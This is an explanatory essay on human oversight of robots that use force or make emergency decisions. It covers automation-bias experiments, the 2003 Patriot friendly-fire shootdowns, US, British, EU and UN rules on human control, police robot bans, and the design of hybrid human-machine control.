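A person can have the authority and time to disagree with a machine and still defer to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own evidence. Overtrust is a broader term, which *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) uses for cases where someone trusts a system, or at least uses it, beyond its capabilities.

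Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people defer to a robot in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile at the building. Each person did this 12 times.

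The robot disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. It had told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong, and that the final decision was theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't avoid causing harm by never firing.

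| Result | Laboratory: 135 students | Online: 423 Americans |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer on whether to kill, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

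Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. After the robot disagreed, the students did barely better than guessing and the online participants did worse. These drops in accuracy apply only to the trials with disagreement, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room influenced students no more than the same robot projected on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time with an animated humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Participants seem to have deferred mainly because they thought the robot was better at the task. On a scale from 1 to 5, the online group rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85.

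Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but this would have been hard for anyone who doubted her own memory. If she expected to be right 55% of the time and the robot 90% of the time, with independent errors, she would expect to disagree with it in 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9, or 46%, of trials. A nearly random robot would disagree with her in about 50%, so she could not easily tell the two apart. Her mistake was to assume that the robot was excellent without evidence of its record.

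Participants still used some independent judgement. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues take the second result as a sign that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back.

The task was deliberately difficult, and participants weren't told during it whether their answers were right. Trained officers who saw the results of their decisions might soon stop listening to a robot that gave random advice. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task didn't resemble real military targeting. In one way, though, it made independent judgement easier than many real systems do, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, whereas Reyes sees the red box first.

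### Following a robot that had already failed

Unlike participants in the drone simulation, those in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) had a record by which to judge the robot, but the study found that they ignored it. A robot led 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a conference room, taking 13 there efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the robot entering the wrong room and circling twice.

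The volunteers closed the door and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through, and all 26 followed it.

The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people. In one version, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people followed even that instruction. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 volunteers left through the marked exit.

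One objection is that the volunteers trusted the experimenters, since people in a university study could reasonably assume that nobody would let a robot lead them into a fire. One reader of Schneier's blog post about the study, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), commented that people do what they think others expect of them. Another wondered what the researchers might have done to the exit signs.

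*Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, partly supports the objection. Participants rated the emergency low for realism, so many may not have believed there was a fire. Few had noticed the exit sign, and some may have followed the robot because they saw nothing else to guide them. However, participants said they trusted the robot.

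In earlier online simulations, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that in real smoke, under time pressure, the robot became an authority figure. An equally good explanation is that participants in the physical experiment trusted the experimenters nearby to keep them safe, while people at home had no experimenters nearby. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) reports a later smoke-alarm experiment with 112 people under various conditions. About 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit, but they too had come to take part in a robot study.

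Better evidence comes from an experiment by Booth and colleagues that Wagner summarises. A robot asked students who had recently received a security warning to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had still let it in. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been relying on the experimenters to keep them safe. However, opening a door feels less dangerous than walking through smoke.

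If the objection is right, the evacuation study exaggerates how much people trust robots, but it may still predict what they would do in a real building. Hotel guests could just as easily assume that the hotel wouldn't install a dangerous robot. More of them might follow a robot that explains itself. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which a robot's directions differed from a crowd's movement. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation.

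The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that such robots must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Their results cast doubt on the second option, because people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. These people may have thought it was fixed, since it was lit up and giving directions again.

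A robot's good record can weaken oversight too. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, they could go on safari or make a dull drive to a village to check that the robot had fed the cat. They checked less as the robot kept succeeding. In the fourth week it failed three days running, and the cat died if its owner had skipped the checks. An officer who has approved 500 correct proposals from a machine may likewise hardly look at the next one, although checking a reliable machine less often is sensible up to a point.

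### Cadets and their adviser

The 2025 field study *Robots in the moral loop*, by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, tested whether people defer on moral questions as well as factual ones. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a human.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. Their assistant then advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, it gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

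The first piece of advice changed the choices of 30 of the 62 cadets (48%). The share was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice. Of all the cadets, about a third finished more protective of civilians than they had started.

Few cadets said they were simply obeying. Some who had worked with the robot rejected its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Many who changed their decision gave the adviser's reason as their own, usually that the new option killed fewer people. This makes deference hard for people to notice in themselves. Reyes might sincerely say he had made up his own mind, even though he would have decided differently without the robot's proposal.

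The dilemma had no correct answer, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument isn't a failure of oversight. In that respect the study is weaker evidence of a problem than the drone simulation, in which following the robot made people measurably less accurate. Every cadet also heard the advice in the same order, so the second round of changes may partly reflect second thoughts about sacrificing civilians that the cadets might have had anyway. The similar results for the two assistants suggest that much of this influence isn't specific to machines, although a group of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

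### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Unlike the participants in these experiments, the crews were professionals who faced real danger.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably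 because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The crew launched the missile themselves, so there was a human in the loop. But the inquiry found weaknesses that affected every condition of effective oversight:

| Condition | What weakened it |
|---|---|
| Information | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. |
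| Time | The crew had about a minute. |
| Skill | Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraq's particular weapons or how to recognise false alarms. |
| Authority | They could hold their fire, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. |

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but uses the word to mean that the crew was working without a direct link to headquarters. Without that link, the crew depended more on the machine.

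On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered one of them to prepare to launch. More people were involved than in the Tornado case, but they did not provide an independent check because the command centre relied on the batteries' reports. Two reports from the same kind of system could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

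The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, reviewed both shootdowns. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to Iraq, where the coalition made about 41,000 flights and engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times.

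A generally reliable system can mislead the person who supervises it. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but the operator makes a decision only when the system reports a threat. Two of the 11 targets covered by the board's figures, or about 18%, were friendly aircraft. An operator who trusted the system because it left almost every aircraft alone would have been far too confident when it reported a threat.

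Long practice on one threat may also have weakened the crews' judgement about others. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

### Who takes the blame

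Critics of nominal oversight argue that it gives operators little control over a machine but holds them responsible for its failures. Investigators can identify the person who pressed the button more easily than the people who wrote the software and planned the training, who were also less directly involved in the death.

Explanations of the Patriot cases depend on what investigators examined. A Washington Post story from December 2004, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation traced White's death to operators at two Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board instead emphasised the identification equipment, poor information sharing between air-defence systems, and Patriot's own design. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

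The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado named eight groups of contributory factors, and the defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

The crew might have prevented the deaths by waiting, since the inquiry thought the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have meant going against their training while a missile seemed to be heading for them, and if it had been real, the delay might have killed them. They acted as a reasonable crew would have with the same screen and the same minute to decide, so it is unfair to blame them, though it would be fair to blame an operator who had a clear picture and plenty of time but approved without looking.

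An ineffective overseer may feel less responsible than others later hold him to be. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in an emergency may feel they can share the blame with a robot if things go badly, much as bystanders feel less responsible when others are present. Reyes might approve a doubtful spray because the software recommended it, and then find that the public holds him responsible. Zwald and colleagues' results for drone operators suggest that he would be blamed more for approving the spray than if the robot had acted alone, even if he had no real chance to spot the error.

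### The case for human judgement

People who have made such decisions themselves often draw the opposite lesson from machine errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) argues that machines should inform decisions to kill in ground combat but never make them. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks soldiers can infer which it is from the context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

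His main example is his own mistake. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility.

The story is good evidence that a human can take responsibility for an error in a way that a machine can't, but it gives little reason to think that humans catch errors. Ramos had information, skill and authority and still got it wrong. He accepts that a system flagging contradictions in his information might have helped.

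He also allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. The Patriot cases are a reason to be cautious about this exception, since both misidentifications happened in the sky and the Tornado was on an ordinary approach to its own base.

His wider claim has some support from the Defense Science Board, which studied the Patriot failures and recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training to make it possible. This was expert judgment, and the board did not test whether operators with more control would have saved the aircraft. Automation also had successes. The board judged that Patriots had certainly stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged and had probably stopped the ninth, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths.

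A person can also bring information that the machine lacks. The Register (2004) retells an incident in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a room shouting "Don't shoot!" The technician wasn't just looking at the crew's screen and gave help that software couldn't have given, though one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

The laboratory results support human judgement only under certain conditions. The students in Holbrook and colleagues' study were right 72% of the time on their own, so they would have done better to ignore a robot that answered at random. Had the robot been right 95% of the time, they would have done better to defer to it. A human is most useful for catching the machine's mistakes, which is possible only if the human doesn't make the same ones. Reyes's approval adds nothing, however skilled and careful he is, if dusk makes an umbrella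 look like a rifle to both him and the software. But if the software misidentifies the umbrella because of its shape, and he can see the woman opening it against the rain, he is very useful.

### Trust in oversight that does little

Most people can't tell these situations apart. When they hear that an officer approves every spray, they may picture the officer studying the scene and thinking about the person in front of the robot. Three quarters of the Americans in ARI's poll wanted "meaningful human judgment" in decisions to use lethal force, but police could have a human press a button without that person exercising any judgment.

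The public may therefore believe that a robot's supervisor provides protection when he doesn't. This conclusion combines surveys of what people think about human control with experiments on what people do when a machine advises them. Researchers could test it directly by describing the same robot to several groups and varying only the supervisor's situation. One group might read that he has a minute to decide and his own camera, and another that he has half a second and sees only the software's red box. If both groups trusted the robot equally, they would be responding to the human's presence rather than to the quality of his oversight.

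Misplaced trust could also lead to more harm. Suppose a robot sprays the wrong person once in every 200 uses, and an officer who approves every use leaves that rate unchanged. If his presence reassures the city enough to increase its use of the robot from 200 to 600 times a year, the robot will spray three wrong people a year instead of one. Residents would feel safer with the officer there, and he would be the obvious person to blame for all three errors.

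## What laws and official policies require of human control

Whether a city may use an officer this way depends partly on how the law describes human control. Official texts and proposals use four main standards. An officer who approves every spray without looking could meet at least two of them.

| Standard | What it requires | Would an officer who approves everything satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
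| Approval of each act | A person agrees before the machine uses force | Yes, on paper |
| "Appropriate" human judgement | People use as much judgement as the situation calls for, possibly all of it before activation | Possibly |
| Meaningful human control | A person understands what the machine will do and can limit its effects | No |
| Ability to intervene | A person can stop the machine | Yes, if the stop button works |

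No single law covers emergency robots. Armies follow weapons policies and the laws of war, American police follow a patchwork of state and city rules, and the European Union has a law on civilian AI.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unlike an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one attacks only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

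Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has no clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept this ambiguity from the 2012 version. The vagueness is partly deliberate. The US government explained in a white paper of August 2018 that the right level of judgement varies with the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand.

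The directive sets no limit on time or area to mark when a commander has exercised too little judgement. Suppose he sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a stretch of empty desert during the next 20 minutes. He has exercised a good deal of judgement, even though he will never see the tank. If he sends the same drone over a town for 12 hours, he knows much less about what it will hit.

US policy on autonomous weapons relies on testing and review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2016 opinion experiment and later joined the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a weapon needs two reviews, one before formal development and one before the military fields it. Early laboratory work is exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration,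 according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover an army robot that decides which wounded soldier to reach first. It excludes unguided munitions too, even if software chose the building that a bomb hits. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this kind of gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

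### Changes in Washington in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on 3 September without any clear public sign of a new version.

The memorandum calls for military AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. This is closer to being able to intervene than to approving each act. Under this definition, someone could monitor a drone, see it hit the wrong car, and correct it before the next attack.

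The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision that envisages a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would put the human on the loop rather than in it. The revision also says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

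A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice, which is compatible with the doctrine because the doctrine describes a possible future. But current practice is weaker protection than a rule because commanders are free to change it.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Liang reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, with more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. These requirements address the operator's information and authority, two of the conditions for effective oversight, though Liang mentions no minimum time for a decision.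 The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, also tried for a time to limit autonomous weapons by contract. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In early 2026 it refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its AI in such weapons, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. Under the June memorandum, national security agencies must make sure that no company can stop them using an AI system they depend on. Any requirement for human control would then have to come from the government.

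Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a command for drones and robots so that it can use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that aims to have the command working by October 2027. The command's mission statement emphasises cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. An operator who has to watch more of them has less time for each decision.

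### Britain's wording

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a phrase similar to the American one. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. A British government could therefore stop having a person select each target without rewriting the policy. It would only have to argue that limits on area, time and type of target were enough involvement.

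### Meaningful human control and the Geneva talks

Campaigners want a stricter standard. Article 36, a British group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out cases in which a person is present but has no real influence. It is usually taken to mean that the person must understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, and be able to limit what it does. No treaty defines the phrase, so its legal force depends on whether governments adopt it and how they define it.

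"Meaningful control" differs most clearly from "appropriate judgement" in the case of a robot sentry that shoots anyone who approaches a base carrying a rifle. A general might argue that he exercised appropriate judgement by choosing which base and fence the sentry guards and during which hours. Someone who insists on meaningful control would ask whether anybody can tell a farmer carrying a shotgun from an attacker before the sentry fires.

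The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, would avoid this argument by banning the sentry. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the committee wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and restricts the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use, as well as supervision by someone who can intervene in time. An autonomous interceptor that shoots down missiles over open sea could be lawful under these proposals.

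According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The article says predictability matters because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike, yet the laws of war still require the attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These laws already apply to autonomous weapons, but they don't specify how closely a person must control one.

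Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said it regretted the missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

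Most governments appear to want further rules. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument to govern autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries want binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel are opposed. The Convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings that week to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

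Even a binding treaty under the Convention would probably not apply to the police, because the Convention covers armed conflict, including civil war, but not riots or ordinary crime. Such a treaty could forbid an army to use the robot sentry without restricting a sheriff who bought the same machine.

### Police robots in San Francisco and elsewhere

San Francisco came close to letting its police kill with robots. California police forces need approval from local elected officials for military equipment, which includes remotely piloted ground vehicles. In 2022 Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, tried to ban robots from using force against anyone by adding a sentence to the draft policy. The police crossed it out and proposed letting robots kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better.

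On 29 November the supervisors approved a version of this by eight votes to three. They added that only a few senior officers could authorise it, and only after trying the alternatives or concluding that they would fail. The police said they had no plans to arm robots with guns but might send one carrying explosives, as the Dallas police had done. A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed the decision, prohibited deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee.

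San Francisco's withdrawn policy would have required someone senior to approve each use, and people would have steered the robots and decided whether to detonate. Critics were therefore objecting to police robots killing at all, rather than demanding more human control. The ban is easier to undo than a treaty, because California requires local officials to review their equipment policies every year and the city's supervisors could lift it by another vote.

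Other places likewise restrict the weapon rather than specifying who must control it:

- Oakland's police considered loading live rounds into a shotgun on a bomb-disposal robot in 2022, then dropped the idea.
- North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but the ban leaves room for less lethal ones such as pepper spray.
- Virginia forbids state and local police to use weaponised drones, with a narrow exception.
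- Federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator has authorised it.

These state and federal laws deal with aircraft, so a law against armed drones would not have applied to the Dallas robot, which travelled on the ground. Where no specific rule exists, the police rely on the general "reasonable officer" test for deadly force.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

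The European Union regulates oversight in more detail. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
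- stop the system in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of what effective oversight needs, though the requirements in Article 14 apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Neither article specifies a minimum time for a decision.

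The law's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks emergency calls, decides which ambulances, fire engines or police to send first, or sorts patients in emergency care. Imagine that an earthquake sends 200 people to a hospital, where software ranks them by urgency and places a man with a crushed leg near the bottom because his pulse is normal. The law requires that a nurse be able to see what the ranking is based on and move him up, but not that she approve each ranking before it takes effect.

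If two nurses checked every patient for 30 seconds, they would need 50 minutes for the whole list, and some patients might die waiting. Checking only the doubtful cases would be faster, but the nurses would depend on the software to identify them. The law leaves this choice to the hospital and the maker.

Article 14 requires human confirmation for one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for the police where they consider it disproportionate.

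The law is less clear about robots that act. A robot that picks which of two trapped people to dig out first is doing something like triage, but the list's triage entry was written for hospital and dispatch software. The police uses on the list include assessing evidence and predicting offending, but not using force. Some robots could still qualify as high-risk, because the law also puts AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products in that category.

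None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because this exclusion depends on how the AI is used rather than who owns it, a search robot that an army lent to firefighters after an earthquake would come within the Act, and the people overseeing it might need controls that its designers had not built in.

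### A robot that loses its link

Suppose an operator is using a robot to pull a wounded woman out of a building when the radio link fails. A man with a rifle steps into the corridor and aims at her. The robot has a gun, and its software could fire the gun, keep pulling her towards the exit, or stop. The table applies each law or policy to this robot as if it belonged to an army, a police force or a civilian rescue service.

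| Text | May it shoot the man? | Must it keep pulling her out? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, semi-autonomous robot | Only if an operator had already selected him | No answer |
| US directive, robot approved as an autonomous weapon | Yes, within the limits of its approval and the laws of war | No answer |
| British policy of 2022 | Possibly, if limits set beforehand are enough involvement | No answer |
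| Red Cross proposals, which are not law | No | No answer |
| San Francisco's decision of December 2022 | No, with or without a link | No answer |
| EU AI Act, civilian robot that counts as high-risk | No specific rule on force | No direct answer, but people must be able to halt it in a safe state |

Under American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that loses communications must not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The man with the rifle appeared after the link failed, so no operator had chosen him and the robot could not fire at him. If the military had approved the same robot as an autonomous weapon, it could. The woman's life could therefore depend on how officials classified the robot years earlier.

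Some of the answers change if the robot has pepper spray instead of a gun. The American directive also covers non-lethal force, so the semi-autonomous robot still couldn't spray the man. San Francisco's prohibition covers deadly force and doesn't settle whether a robot may spray someone without an operator.

The right-hand column has the larger gap because the weapons rules restrict what a robot may do to the man but set out no duty to the woman. The EU's requirement comes closest to filling this gap, but a stop button is useless to an operator who has lost the link, so the designers have to decide in advance what the robot does alone. They also have to define a safe state, which for most machines means standing still. Here, a robot that stood still would harm nobody and comply with every restriction on force in the table, but it would leave the woman in front of the rifle.

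## The case for hybrid control and how to design it

A robot that might lose its link in front of a gunman needs instructions that somebody wrote beforehand. Those instructions don't have to leave every decision to a person or every decision to the machine. The robot could pull a wounded woman towards the exit by itself, for example, but need an officer's approval before it fired at anyone. The argument for this kind of hybrid control has four premises:

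1. People and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.
2. Delay costs lives, so some people will die if a robot waits for a person before every action.
3. Radio links break, so a robot will sometimes have to manage without its operator.
4. The public accepts some decisions by machines but not others.

If this is true, designers should let the machine make only those decisions that are urgent, that it makes well and that people will accept from it, and leave the rest to a person. Critics object that a hybrid can combine the weaknesses of human and autonomous control, so that a victim waits for a person who then approves the machine's mistake.

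### Catching a robot's mistakes

Gabrecht (2016), in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, tested whether a person and a fallible robot search better together than a person alone. Her participants explored a simulated office building after an explosion, looking for casualties and, in harder versions, for hazard signs and bombs. They also counted boxes on a second screen, because real operators usually have other tasks. Thirty-nine people could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it drive and identify targets itself. The robot made no mistakes for a third of them, had one lapse for another third, and had two for the rest. Another 13 drove manually throughout.

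| Control | Targets found | Extra time, compared with the robot driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 86% | 34% |
| Shared with an error-free robot | 97% | 12% |
| Shared with a robot that lapsed once | 91% | 26% |
| Shared with a robot that lapsed twice | 88% | 28% |

Only the error-free robot was significantly better than manual control. The thesis's abstract calls this robot 97% reliable, but 97% is the share of targets that the people and the robot found together.

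The trial is weaker evidence against hybrids than it looks. Gabrecht puts the reliability of the imperfect robots at between 62% and 78%, so we can't tell how a 90% reliable robot would have done. With 13 people per group, she could also have missed a modest benefit. Sharing control also left people more attention for other work. Those with an imperfect robot answered 72% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 55% for those who drove by hand.

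The results give more reason to doubt that people will catch the robot's mistakes. Teams found 96% of the targets in moderately cluttered rooms but 88% in the most cluttered ones. In the most cluttered rooms, participants overlooked some of the same targets as the robot. They therefore noticed fewer of its failures, and it appeared to be doing better than in the less cluttered rooms. This suggests that a supervisor may be least useful in heavy wreckage, even though the robot needs the most help there.

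A simple map feature did help by showing where the robot planned to stop and look around. In interviews, participants often said they used these planned stops to see which areas the robot would skip. They could then take over before it missed anything, which is easier than noticing the gap afterwards.

### Delay, broken links and public acceptance

Delay does more harm in some emergencies than in others. The Dallas police could argue for hours while Johnson stayed in his corridor, whereas a gunman among pupils may shoot someone every few seconds. Avoiding delay is therefore a reason for autonomy only in some emergencies.

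*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, gives the example of a disaster robot that an operator steers while the connection is good and that continues the rescue by itself when the connection is poor. A robot that can lose its connection needs a default behaviour, but this alone doesn't justify giving it more autonomy, because the default could be to stop.

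The public seems to distinguish between kinds of decision, as Moshkina and Arkin found with reconnaissance and crowd control. Firefighters make a similar distinction. *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups about swarms, or large groups of simple robots, with 23 fire and rescue staff in Britain and Spain. Afterwards, 15 of the 23 said semi-autonomous robots would be most useful.

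They wanted robots to map buildings, find casualties and set up radio links, while a person took responsibility for decisions. They worried, for instance, that a robot might open a window and let in air that would feed the fire. One participant imagined the headline if the robots failed: "Firefighters sit outside and do nothing while robots sacrifice and get it wrong".

The people who ran these sessions were building swarms and had just explained the benefits of swarms, though semi-autonomy was already the most popular choice before that. "Semi-autonomous" is also vague, since a firefighter who wants to approve each action and one who only wants a stop button could both have chosen it. A design the public accepts could still be unsafe.

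### Approval before force

In the simplest hybrid, the robot needs a human's approval to use force and does everything else on its own. Suppose a school's robot finds a man with a rifle in a corridor. It sends an officer live video and its reason for identifying him as the attacker, and requests approval to use force. Her approval should cover only this man and expire after a second or two, because he may drop the rifle or a pupil may run in front of him.

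Waiting for her is worthwhile only if she prevents more harm than the delay causes, which is true while

(m − h) × W > r × t

Here, m is the chance that the robot would use force wrongly by itself, and h is the chance that it would do so with her approval. The delay is t seconds, and each second adds r to the risk that a victim dies. W is how bad one wrongful use of force is compared with one death from delay. The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the harm that waiting causes.

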